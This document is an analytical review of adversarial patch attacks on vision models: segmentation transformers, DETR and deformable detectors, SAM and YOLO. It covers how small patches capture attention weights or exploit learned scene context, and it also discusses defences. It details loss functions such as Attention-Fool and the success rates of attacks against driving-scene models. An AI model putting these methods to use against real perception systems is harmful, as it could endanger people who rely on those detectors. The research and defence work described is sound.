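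The three models that use the UPerNet decoder give the fairest comparison. On Permute, the score was 5.86% with ConvNeXt, 20.81% with Swin and 79.16% with DeiT. UPerNet includes the same kind of pyramid pooling as PSPNet, which Nakka and Salzmann had found highly vulnerable to distant changes. This pooling gave even the ConvNeXt model a path from the corner to every pixel, but the attack still failed to relabel the image, so pooling does not always carry enough of the patch's signal to change distant labels.

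Two other models help separate the effect of attention from that of the rest of the transformer design. PoolFormer has the general layout of a transformer but replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring positions, and it scored about the same as the convolutional networks. The non-local network has a convolutional backbone with global attention on top, and it was much more vulnerable than FCN, although their backbones also differ in depth.

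SeMask and Segmenter scored almost the same on clean images, with mIoUs of 49.35% and 49.66%, but the attacker's score was more than twice as high on Segmenter, so higher accuracy does not explain the results.

### Labels outside the patch

For four of the models, Yuan and colleagues also counted correctly labelled pixels outside the patch, which measures the remote effect more directly.

| Model | Clean images | Permute | Strip |
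|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, ResNet-50 | 80.22% | 9.10% | 9.43% |
| SegFormer, MiT | 82.10% | 7.57% | 3.63% |
| SeMask, Swin | 82.96% | 34.53% | 36.42% |
| UPerNet, Swin | 82.33% | 41.60% | 44.61% |

The networks with global attention lost nearly all their correct labels outside the patch. The non-local network kept only 9% of them. Its Permute score was 40.42%, so the attack often produced a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted. The Swin models lost about half of their correct labels. Their windowed attention reduced the damage, but labels still changed well beyond the area next to the patch.

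The patch's position made little difference to SegFormer. On Permute, the attacker's score ranged from 46.59% to 49.32% across the four corners and was 52.39% with the patch in the centre. A patch in a corner is up to twice as far from the most distant pixel as a patch in the centre, so a signal that faded quickly with distance should have produced a much larger gap. Size mattered more, with the score rising from 31.69% for a patch 100 pixels wide to 55.55% for one 175 pixels wide.

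The ranking also held under different attacks. Yuan and colleagues tested the DeiT, SegFormer and SeMask models with ten methods, including Mirsky's and two that directly target attention. DeiT was the most vulnerable and SeMask the least under all ten, on both tasks. They did not publish the same comparison for the models without attention, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap between those models and the models with attention.

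Windowed attention may not have the same advantage in other tasks. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding by Mao and others that, in image classifiers, Swin's windowed attention was less robust than global attention to noise spread over the whole image. Their explanation is that a classifier with global attention can use undamaged evidence elsewhere when noise disrupts an important region. In a segmentation network under a patch attack, the same connections spread the damage from one region to the rest of the image. They tested a change to the attention weights as a defence.

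### Later tests on driving scenes

The most extensive recent comparison covers 15 segmentation models for driving. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, altered part of each image and scored the altered and unaltered parts separately. If M is the altered area and $\overline{M}$ everything else, then for one image the score outside the altered area is

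$$A_{\overline M}=\frac{\text{correctly labelled pixels in }\overline M}{\text{all pixels in }\overline M}$$

Their alterations included natural damage to one region, such as noise or bad weather, and adversarial changes. Transformers coped well with natural damage but were highly vulnerable to adversarial changes, while convolutional models showed the opposite pattern. This fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation, because a network that draws on the whole image can use undamaged regions to make up for a blurred one but is also more exposed to a region that an attacker controls. The adversarial changes were localised perturbations, whereas most other studies used visible patches. The score includes pixels right beside the altered area as well as distant ones.

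Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also found that an attacker can affect more pixels than a single attack shows. One perturbation has to relabel many pixels at once, and a change that helps with one may hinder another, so they repeated the attack in the same area, each time targeting only the regions that earlier attempts had left unaffected. Some regions that had seemed robust then changed labels. A car that keeps its label under a general attack from a remote patch may therefore still be vulnerable to a patch aimed at that car alone.

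Other recent patch tests on Cityscapes differ on how far the damage spreads in SegFormer. In an example from Shekhar and colleagues, a patch in the centre caused SegFormer to label sky and vegetation on the left and at the top of the image as building. In the *OmniPatch* examples, the errors were centred on the patch in every model, including SegFormer. SegFormer's mIoU also fell the least of the six models in that study, by 8.8% of its clean score, compared with 16.1% for the convolutional PIDNet-S.

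The attacks had different aims, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Shekhar and colleagues trained their patch only against SegFormer. OmniPatch had to work on both SegFormer and PIDNet-S, and its training penalised changes that helped against one but hurt against the other. This favours patterns that work on both models, and PIDNet-S has no global attention for such a pattern to exploit. Yuan and colleagues fitted patches to individual images and did the most damage, reducing SegFormer's mIoU on Cityscapes from 78.56% to 23.62% with a patch 100 pixels wide. The patches in the other two studies were twice as wide but had to work on any image. The image sizes also differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

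### Segment Anything and open-vocabulary models

Many newer models let the user specify what to find. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, outlines the object at a given point or in a given box without naming its class. In *Robustness of SAM*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained universal patches covering between 0.5% and 5% of the image and found that even the smallest could prevent SAM from outlining the object correctly. Their score compares the whole outline before and after the attack, so it does not separate damage under the patch from damage elsewhere.

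Most later attacks on SAM have used faint noise instead of a patch. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which attacks the video model SAM2, divides earlier work into noise fitted to one image and noise that works on many. Some of those attacks stop SAM from segmenting one chosen object, but the noise may cover that object, so they do not necessarily act from a distance. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks SAM3 through point, box and text prompts.

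Mask2Former, a segmentation transformer, restricts some of its attention to the area of each predicted object, which could limit the influence of distant parts of the image. This restriction slowed whole-image noise attacks but did not prevent them. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, Mask2Former appeared slightly more robust than other models after 20 attack steps, but after 40 steps with a limit of 2 brightness levels out of 255, its mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer.

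The closest recent test of open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects from a text description, put the patch on the target. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) pasted a patch over the centre of a person and counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a grey square of the same size. The patch defeated the larger Grounding DINO transformer in 54.9% of these images, the transformer RT-DETRv2 in 61.9%, and the mostly convolutional YOLO11s in 78.3%. When the patch covers the object, its signal need not travel far, so global attention gives the attacker less of an advantage.

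Liang and colleagues also recorded where the wrong boxes appeared. On street scenes, the larger Grounding DINO model failed on 40.2% of the counted images, and about half of those failures involved a box that matched neither the person nor the patch. Some of these boxes may be false detections away from the patch, like Huang and colleagues' boats. Others may fit the person too loosely, because any box with an IoU below 0.5 counted as a miss.

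## How a patch captures attention weights

An attention layer connects a patch to every other position, but the patch has little effect on those positions if its attention weight stays near the average. Because the weights depend on the image, an attacker can design a patch that raises its own weight at many positions at once.

### How quickly the weight grows

Suppose a patch fills one of 1,024 tokens, the usual name for the feature vectors that an attention layer works on. If every other token has a score of 0 and the patch token has a score of a, softmax gives the patch a weight of

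$$m=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+1023}$$

| Patch token's score | Patch's weight | Left for the other 1,023 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% |
| 7 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% |

At a score of 10, the attention output at a pedestrian's position is almost entirely the patch's value vector. The pedestrian's other tokens together have less than 4% of the weight, so they contribute little to each other's outputs.

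The pedestrian's existing features partly survive, because a transformer adds the attention layer's output to them instead of replacing them. Each layer also has several heads, which are parallel attention operations with their own queries and keys, and a patch may capture only some of them.

### Why one key can attract most queries

The attacker controls the patch's key directly but has much less control over the queries elsewhere in the image. An attention score is high when the query and the key are both long and point in similar directions. If the queries pointed in many different directions, moving the key towards some of them would move it away from others.

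In trained transformers, the queries often lie close together and far from the keys. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed how this lets one key attract nearly all the queries. It used a simplified attention layer in which each token's vector x has d random entries with mean μ and variance 1. The token's query is −wx and its key is wx, where w is the scale of the learned weights. In every entry, the queries then have mean −wμ and the keys have mean wμ, both with standard deviation w, so the two means are 2|μ| standard deviations apart.

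Suppose the attacker lowers every entry of the patch's vector by ε. Its score with query i rises by

$$\Delta a_i=\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}x_{if}$$

where $x_{if}$ is entry f of token i's vector. The average rise is w²εμ√d, and the standard deviation across queries is w²ε. With w = 1, μ = 1, d = 64 and ε = 1, the patch's score rises by 8 on average and by between 6 and 10 for about 95% of the queries. With μ = 0, the average rise is zero, and the score goes up for half the queries and down for the other half.

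Lovisotto and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which at least 95% of the queries gave the patch at least 99% of their attention. This ε fell as the weights became larger, as the vector length d increased and as the inputs moved further from zero, which agrees with the formula. Vector length matters partly because a limit on each entry allows a larger total change in a longer vector. If the limit were on the total change instead, the average rise would not depend on d.

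Trained models tend to meet all three conditions. Their vectors are long by design, and the normalisation before each attention layer usually includes a learned offset, which moves the inputs away from zero. To check the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied the query and key matrices and calculated the largest singular value of the product, which is the most the product can stretch any vector. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, this value was 0.80 before training and 61 afterwards. In DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe, it reached 175.

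These singular values don't predict which model is easier to attack. DeiT-B had larger values than ViT-B in all six reported layers, yet it held up better against the patches. The largest singular value measures stretching only in the direction that the matrix stretches most, and a patch may be unable to produce a change in that direction.

### Why ordinary attacks miss the weakness

When the patch changes slightly, the output at position i changes by

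$$dy_i=\sum_j m_{ij}\,dv_j+\sum_j dm_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first sum is the effect of new values under the old weights, and the second is the effect of new weights on the old values. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the corresponding gradients in ViT, DeiT and the detection transformer DETR. In most layers, the gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the overall gradient is therefore guided mainly by the values, almost as if the weights were constant. The imbalance was smaller in the last layers of some models, where the ratio approached one half.

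Softmax explains much of this. The derivative of a weight m with respect to its own score is m(1 − m). In the example with 1,024 tokens, as the patch's score rises from 0 to 7 to 10, this derivative goes from 0.001 to 0.25 to 0.04. If a patch starts with an ordinary score, the first small increases barely change its weight, although a larger increase would give it most of the weight.

Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding the scores themselves, before softmax. For head h in layer l, their loss is the patch token's average score over all n queries:

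$$L_{hl}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a^{hl}_{ip}$$

where p is the patch token. They combined the heads and layers as $\log\sum_{h,l}e^{L_{hl}}$, which gives the most weight to the heads where the attack is already succeeding. They also rescaled the queries and keys so that every head had vectors of similar average length. This step was essential. Without it, ViT-B still classified about 80% of images correctly under attack.

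The attacker maximises this loss together with the usual one, which rewards wrong predictions. Lovisotto and colleagues named the method Attention-Fool. Other researchers developed Patch-Fool at the same time. It also draws attention to a patch, but its loss uses the attention weights after softmax.

*Corrupting Attention* provides the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of loss, although it uses faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch. The noise was meant to flatten the attention weights of tokens on detected objects in a DETR model. With the same noise limit and number of steps, the noise cut mAP from 42.1 to 7.96 when the loss used the weights and to 0.97 when it used the scores.

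### Attacking one token in an image classifier

Lovisotto and colleagues first tested Attention-Fool on image classifiers. They put a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where it filled exactly one token. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224×224 image and 0.17% of a 384×384 one. These classifiers have an extra class token, which gathers information from the image and supplies the final prediction. One version of the loss therefore rewarded only the score between the patch's key and the class token's query.

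The table shows the share of images each model still classified correctly. All the attacks took 250 steps and used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary loss | Attention loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
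| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention loss made a clear difference to ViT-B on the larger images but very little to DeiT-B. For the DeiT models, a better optimiser mattered more. Without momentum, the ordinary loss left DeiT-B correct on 36.0% of images, and adding the attention loss lowered this only to 33.7%. Some of the robustness that earlier tests found in transformers may therefore have come from generally weak optimisation rather than from the small gradient through softmax.

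The attention loss also did little to help force a particular wrong answer. With ViT-B, the ordinary loss produced the attacker's chosen class on 42.7% of images, and the combined loss did so on 43.6%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspected that they had balanced the two losses badly for this task. Another possible reason is that a high attention weight only determines how much of the patch's value vector the other tokens receive. To produce a chosen class, that vector must also contain the right features.

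### Natural damage and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, asked whether attention makes a classifier more vulnerable to damage in general or only to damage designed by an attacker. They trained ResNets with the same settings as DeiT models of similar size, because training settings alone can change an attack's success rate. In a small ResNet, for instance, adding one normalisation technique to another raised the rate from 51.3% to 71.1%.

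They divided each image into the 196 tiles that DeiT turns into tokens. For natural damage, they applied 15 types of corruption at full strength to randomly chosen tiles. For the adversarial tests, they optimised the pixels of one or more tiles for up to 10,000 steps. The table shows how often each model misclassified images that both had originally classified correctly.

| Altered tiles | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
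|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160, natural corruption | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT coped better with natural corruption but much worse with adversarial tiles. Gu and colleagues attributed both results to attention. In their example images, DeiT gave little attention to naturally corrupted tiles, even on the main object, but its attention shifted to an adversarial tile.

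Their measurements show a weaker effect than their explanation suggests. They argued that the attacked tile's attention weight comes close to 1, but their published figures are for gradients, which indicate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. The adversarial tile covers 0.5% of the image and accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet-50. The DeiT-small figure is about four times the tile's share of the image, a clear shift towards the patch, but most of the gradient was still elsewhere.

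Comparisons with other architectures are stronger evidence that attention contributes to DeiT's vulnerability. Like DeiT, MLP-Mixer divides an image into tiles and passes information between all of them, but it uses fixed weights instead of attention. One adversarial tile fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50, so passing information between all tiles does not by itself explain DeiT's higher rate. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. When Gu and colleagues changed the softmax in DeiT to spread the weights more evenly, the attack became less effective.

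### Moving the patch off the token grid

The tiles also make these attacks sensitive to small movements. DeiT passes each 16×16 tile through a single learned transformation. Moving the patch by one pixel pushes one row or column of its pixels into the next tile and shifts the rest within their tile, so the token's features may change completely. Moving it by 16 pixels puts the same pixels in another tile, and only the position code differs.

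Gu and colleagues moved finished patches without retraining them:

| Movement | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| 1 pixel vertically or horizontally | about 0.3% | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| 16 pixels vertically or horizontally | 8.1% to 8.4% | 28.4% to 29.2% |

Patches have been described as still highly effective after being moved to another tile. That is reasonable for DeiT-tiny, where the patch kept almost half of its success, but in DeiT-small it lost more than four fifths.

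An attacker can partly avoid the problem by optimising the patch at a position that isn't aligned with the grid. Patches trained at random positions fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time.

When Gu and colleagues trained a new patch for each tile, the attack's success rate on DeiT was nearly the same everywhere in the image, but on ResNet it was highest in the centre, even for photographs whose main object was in a corner. Lovisotto and colleagues similarly found that moving the patch from the corner to the centre reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1% but barely changed DeiT-B's.

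These results show that a small patch far from the main object can draw a classifier's attention and change the label, but classifiers don't make separate predictions for individual objects, so the results can't show whether such a prediction would change. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent test on classifiers, made four models miss a person in 40% to nearly 100% of images, including 65% for the recent DINOv3. It shows even less about attention capture, because it didn't measure attention and its randomly placed patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, often hiding part of the person.

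### Missing objects in DETR

DETR provides much better evidence of a remote effect because it makes a separate prediction for each object. It runs an image through a convolutional ResNet, then passes each position in the feature map to a transformer as a token. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked four versions, with a 50-layer or 101-layer ResNet and with or without dilation in its last stage. Dilation doubled the width and height of the feature map, which raised the minimum number of tokens from 625 to 2,500.

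They used 100 photographs from the COCO dataset, resized so that the shorter side was 800 pixels. The patch was centred 80 pixels from the top and left edges, and they optimised it for 1,000 steps to make DETR label everything as background. The attention loss rewarded attention to only one token, at the patch's location, and only in the transformer's first layer. Before calculating mAP, they removed every real or predicted box that the patch covered by more than half, so the score mainly reflects objects elsewhere.

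The results below are for a 64×64 patch, which covered at most 0.64% of the image.

| ResNet backbone | mAP, no attack | Ordinary loss | Attention loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| 50 layers, dilated | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| 101 layers | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 101 layers, dilated | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The paper's headline result, an mAP below 3%, applies only to the undilated 101-layer version, but the attention loss strengthened the attack on all four versions. Against the undilated 101-layer version, capturing attention in the first layer was enough to make the model miss nearly every object, even without rewarding wrong predictions. With both losses, dilation made the 50-layer version more vulnerable and the 101-layer version slightly less so.

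Smaller patches did less damage. With both losses and a 48×48-pixel patch, mAP was 34.9 for the undilated 50-layer version and 18.9 for the dilated one. For the 101-layer versions, it was 9.8 undilated and 17.1 dilated.

To find out how the patch worked, Lovisotto and colleagues left it in the image but replaced the targeted token with the same token from the clean image. In the undilated 101-layer version, mAP rose from 2.1 to 48.9. In the other three versions, it returned to within 1.4 points of its value without an attack. So nearly all of the damage passed through one token out of hundreds or thousands.

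This test also controls for the patch covering part of the scene. The patch still hid the same pixels after the token was replaced, yet most of the lost detections returned. For patches trained with only the ordinary loss, replacing the same token recovered about four points at most. Their effect must have reached the transformer mainly through other tokens, which the convolutional backbone had also altered.

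However, the replacement doesn't separate the effect of the token's key from that of its value, because the transformer computes both from the backbone's feature map, where the token was restored. The patch may have drawn high attention weights through its key and also supplied harmful features through its value.

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, objected that the DETR experiment did not test whether patches transfer to other models and did not cover DETR variants. The first objection is fair, but Lovisotto and colleagues had attacked the same four DETR versions that Nazeri and colleagues evaluated, so the second applies only to other designs. When Nazeri and colleagues tested whole-image noise, attacks transferred well among those four versions but poorly to Faster R-CNN.

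Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, doubted that one patch can easily attract every query. They argued that objects and background have very different features, and in an example from a detector, a patch trained to attract attention had its strongest effect nearby. They therefore placed patches inside the object's box and tried to attract only that object's queries, which improved transfer between detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues' 101-layer models lost nearly all their detections, and Wang and Li's example does not outweigh that result, but the 50-layer version's mAP of 21 suggests that capture is often incomplete. Fitting a patch to one image and one known network is also easier than making a patch that works on unfamiliar detectors.

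### Detectors that read only a few points

Making one key more attractive does little against the deformable attention in many newer detectors, because each query samples only a few points, often four per head, and most queries may never sample that key. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) tried an attack based on Attention-Fool against Deformable DETR. Even with larger patches, the attack did not effectively reduce the detector's accuracy.

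They then trained patches to change the locations that the queries sampled. Their loss measured the distance between each query's points and a location chosen by the attacker, and rewarded high weights for those points. In one version, a source patch redirected the points to a second patch, whose pattern was designed to spoil the detections. Patches covering less than 0.4% of a 768×768 image reduced average precision to zero on 40 test images.

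A source patch cannot move a distant query's points directly, because the query computes them from its own features. It must first change those features, through either the convolutional backbone or earlier attention layers. This may be why spacing several patches evenly across the image worked better than scattering them at random. Alam and colleagues did not keep the patches away from objects, so their single-image results do not measure a purely remote effect.

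Their test with several cameras is more suggestive. The detector combined seven views of the same area, and queries from one view could read points in all the others. The attack still worked when patches appeared in only some views, and patches covering 0.1% of the total image area reduced detection accuracy to zero.

An attack can also break attention without capturing it. The noise in *Corrupting Attention* was designed to make the attention weights equal, so it gave no token a high weight, but DETR still lost almost all its detections. Random noise of the same strength reduced mAP only to 39.9. Equalizing the weights also worked against detectors with deformable attention, without moving the points that each query samples. It is unknown whether a small patch could do this from a distance.

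### Attention sinks

Even without an attacker, some tokens, called attention sinks, attract unusual amounts of attention. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that vision transformers produce a few such tokens with very large feature vectors, mainly in plain areas of background, and use them for internal computations. Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image, and the large vectors disappeared from the image tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out that registers move the sink out of the image without eliminating it.

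Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the effect in one model to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. They copied those neurons' highest activation to a randomly chosen token and set it to zero everywhere else, which moved both the large vector and the class token's attention to that location. So a few internal values can determine where much of the attention goes. The researchers edited these values inside the network, whereas an attacker would have to find pixels that produce the same activations.

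Becoming a sink might not help an attacker who wants to insert a particular object or label, because sink tokens lose the content of their own part of the image. Jiang and colleagues used this to block attacks in which written words cause CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to misclassify an object. Moving the sinks onto the words increased attention to those tokens but cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the words. A patch could still hide objects by drawing attention away from them, as the DETR attack aimed to do.

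Registers do not appear to make a model more robust in general. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked four sizes of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, with and without registers. Segmentation mIoU fell from above 40% to 2.8–4.7% without registers and 2.1–4.6% with them. Those attacks added faint noise to the whole image, which can disrupt every token directly, so they don't show whether registers would make it harder for a small patch to capture attention.

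## Learned reliance on scene context

Training determines how much each pixel affects a prediction, within the limits set by the network's architecture. Context reliance is how much a trained model uses evidence from outside an object to recognise it. If a model relies heavily on context, an attacker may be able to hide an object by corrupting the evidence around it.

### What training teaches a network to use

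Two networks with the same architecture, and therefore the same theoretical receptive field, can rely on context to very different degrees. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, using small artificial images of handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. They trained a U-Net on images in which every digit appeared equally often with every texture, then trained the same design on images in which one digit always appeared with a particular texture somewhere in the background. On test images without that link, networks trained with the link were clearly worse at segmenting the linked digit. The drop in performance was larger if the texture had never appeared with any other digit during training.

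In real photographs, Hoyer and colleagues removed everything outside an object, then searched for the smallest area they had to restore to recover the network's original class score. In one picture, a network had labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and removing the road corrected the label. On Cityscapes, bicycles made up 22% of the important context for correctly labelled riders, but 10% for riders mislabelled as pedestrians.

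Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed one object at a time from ADE20K photographs, filled the gap with plausible background, and checked how well a segmentation network labelled everything else. Removing cars significantly changed the IoU for road in 21% of cases and for sidewalk in 22%, with predictions sometimes changing far from the edit. Training the same architecture with edited images added to the training set reduced these figures to 9% and 14%, and raised mIoU on ordinary images from 0.377 to 0.385.

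Reliance on context also tends to reflect how often objects appear together in the training data. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) reports that 97% of surfboards in one training set appeared with a person, while only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. In some images, reversing three background features inside the network made it miss the surfboard. The detector YOLOv6 also missed a frisbee after the researchers painted out the dog beside it. The typical effect was much weaker, with reversal of the dog features lowering the frisbee's score by only about 6%.

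Detectors from 2026 still depend on context. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including YOLO26 and the transformer RF-DETR, on photographs with a single labelled object. When they kept the object but replaced the background with another scene, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector.

Pasting an object into a new scene could itself make the object harder to detect, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also divided unedited photographs into five groups by how strongly each object's class is associated with the type of scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the group with the weakest associations than in the middle group. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the group with the strongest associations, so a typical setting does not always help. Object size and clutter may also differ between the groups,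 which could account for part of these gaps.

Unsuitable backgrounds mostly prevented detections rather than lowering their confidence. In the edited images with the least suitable backgrounds, the share of objects that received any well-placed box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. But these tests replaced the entire background, and a patch in the corner changes only a small part of it.

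### Imitation and flooding

A remote patch could exploit learned connections in two ways. It could imitate contextual evidence by producing features like those of a different scene, or it could produce features so large that they overwhelm the evidence from the object, whether or not they resemble any real scene.

Suppose a detector's score for a car is

$$s = o + wc$$

where o is the evidence from the car itself, c is a feature of the surroundings, and w is the weight that the detector learned to give that feature. The detector reports a car if s is above 0. In ordinary images, c ranges from −1 in a dining room to 1 on a street.

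If o = 1 and w = 1.5, a car on a street scores 2.5. A patch that changes c to −1 lowers the score to −0.5, and the detector misses the car. This is imitation, because a real dining room could also produce c = −1.

If w = 0.1 instead, the same change only lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.9. To hide the car, the attacker has to push c below −10, far outside its normal range. This is flooding, which can exploit a connection that has little effect in ordinary images.

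Imitation should work best when the detector relies heavily on context, and its effect should depend on which objects and scenes go together. Flooding should depend less on the scene's meaning, and limiting the size of features should prevent it. A real patch could combine the two.

### Hiding objects with a patch in the corner

In *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection* (2019), later retitled *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues set out to show that attackers can exploit context. The older detector R-CNN processed each candidate region separately, so it could not use anything outside the region. Detectors such as YOLO process the whole image at once, which is faster and more accurate but lets distant pixels influence each predicted box.

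The attack targeted YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC. The images were 416×416 pixels, and the patch was a 100×100 square near the top left corner, covering just under 6% of the image. The experiment excluded images in which the patch overlapped an object of the chosen class. For the person class, this left 1,286 of 2,097 images.

YOLO multiplies a box's objectness score by its class probabilities. The main attack left the objectness score alone and lowered only the probability of the chosen class c:

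$$z^*=\arg\max_z \sum_{g\in G_c} -\log P\big(c \mid \text{object at } g;\ x\odot(1-m)+z\odot m\big)$$

Here z is the patch, m is the mask that marks its position, and $G_c$ is the set of grid locations that match real objects of class c. Each patch started out black. The attack stopped when the detector no longer found the class or after 250 steps.

The patch cut mAP by about 21 points, while the white control patch did not lower it. In one image, the detector changed a car's label to "dining table" with high confidence. Saha and colleagues argued that the patch changed how the model interpreted the whole scene.

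The effect varied between classes. Average precision fell by more than 30 points for trains, aeroplanes, cows and birds, but by only 5 points for dining tables and about 10 for bicycles, chairs and bottles. A detector might well rely on the surroundings of aeroplanes and birds, which often appear against the sky, but dining tables also tend to appear in predictable settings, and the patch had little effect on them.

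For the universal attack, Saha and colleagues trained one patch per class on half of the images and tested it on the other half. The table shows the results by size.

| Patch width | Share of image | mAP, patch fitted to each image | mAP, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.04% | 76.85% |
| 50 pixels | 1.4% | 73.77% | 76.47% |
| 75 pixels | 3.3% | 66.79% | 72.25% |
| 100 pixels | 5.8% | 55.42% | 56.24% |

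The smallest universal patch had almost no effect, but the largest did nearly as much damage as patches fitted to individual images. For aeroplanes it did more damage than they did, cutting average precision from 79.25% to 29.66%, while the fitted patches cut it from 75.05% to 40.89%. A patch fitted to one image should do at least as well as a universal one, so 250 steps were probably too few to fit the patch for some images. All the patches stayed in the same corner during training and testing, so the results don't show whether they would work in other positions.

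They also attacked the same detector on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, using square crops from the middle of each frame. Universal patches reduced average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC photographs instead of driving scenes, which may explain its low accuracy without a patch.

A separate attack lowered the objectness scores instead of the class probabilities and reduced mAP to 58.49% after up to 2,000 steps per image. The patch could therefore suppress evidence that an object was present, as well as evidence about its class.

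### Making the detector use less context

If these patches depend on distant evidence, a detector that uses less of it should be harder to fool. Saha and colleagues tested this by changing YOLOv2's architecture or training in several ways. The table gives the results for universal patches.

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, clean images | mAP, with patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85% | 56.24% | 20.61 |
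| Late filters reduced to 1×1 | 59.55% | 59.57% | −0.02 |
| Trained on out-of-context objects | 65.67% | 60.35% | 5.32 |
| Penalty on feature gradients outside the box | 76.09% | 64.84% | 11.25 |
| Penalty on gradients at the input pixels | 65.80% | 48.97% | 16.83 |
| Adversarial training, 30-step patches | 70.47% | 50.47% | 20.00 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000-step patches | 64.01% | 41.55% | 22.46 |

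In the second row, the detector's later layers use 1×1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions, so these layers no longer widen the receptive field. In the standard YOLOv2 layout, the earlier layers give each output a theoretical receptive field about 180 pixels wide, so roughly four fifths of the detector's 169 grid cells have no connection to the corner patch. The largest loss for any class was 1.2 points.

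This change lowered clean mAP by about 17 points, but not all of the drop came from losing context. The detector also lost capacity, because a 1×1 filter has a ninth of the weights of a 3×3 filter, and objects wider than 180 pixels no longer fit inside one output's receptive field.

The out-of-context version changes what the detector learns but not its architecture. Saha and colleagues cut objects out of one training image and pasted them into another at the same position, blurring the edges. The new surroundings were therefore a poor guide to an object's class. With this training, the damage from the patch fell by about three quarters.

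Lower clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the smaller drop, given the results for the version with a penalty at the input pixels. The two versions had almost the same clean mAP, 65.67% and 65.80%, but the patch lowered the first by 5 points and the second by 17. The adversarially trained versions were also less accurate than the original, and the patch still lowered their mAP by 20 points or more.

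The best compromise was a penalty on the features just before the layers that the 1×1 test altered. During training, Saha and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature-map position affected a detected object's class score $y^c$:

$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|,\qquad \hat\beta_{ij}=\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}},\qquad L=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

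Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in channel k at position (i, j), and B is the object's box. The loss L is lowest when the entire gradient comes from inside the box. The loss adapts to each object's size, so the network can still use a large part of the image for a large object.

This version was almost as accurate as the original detector on clean images, and the patch did about half as much damage. It also had a higher mAP against patches fitted to individual images, at 61.31% compared with 55.42% for the original.

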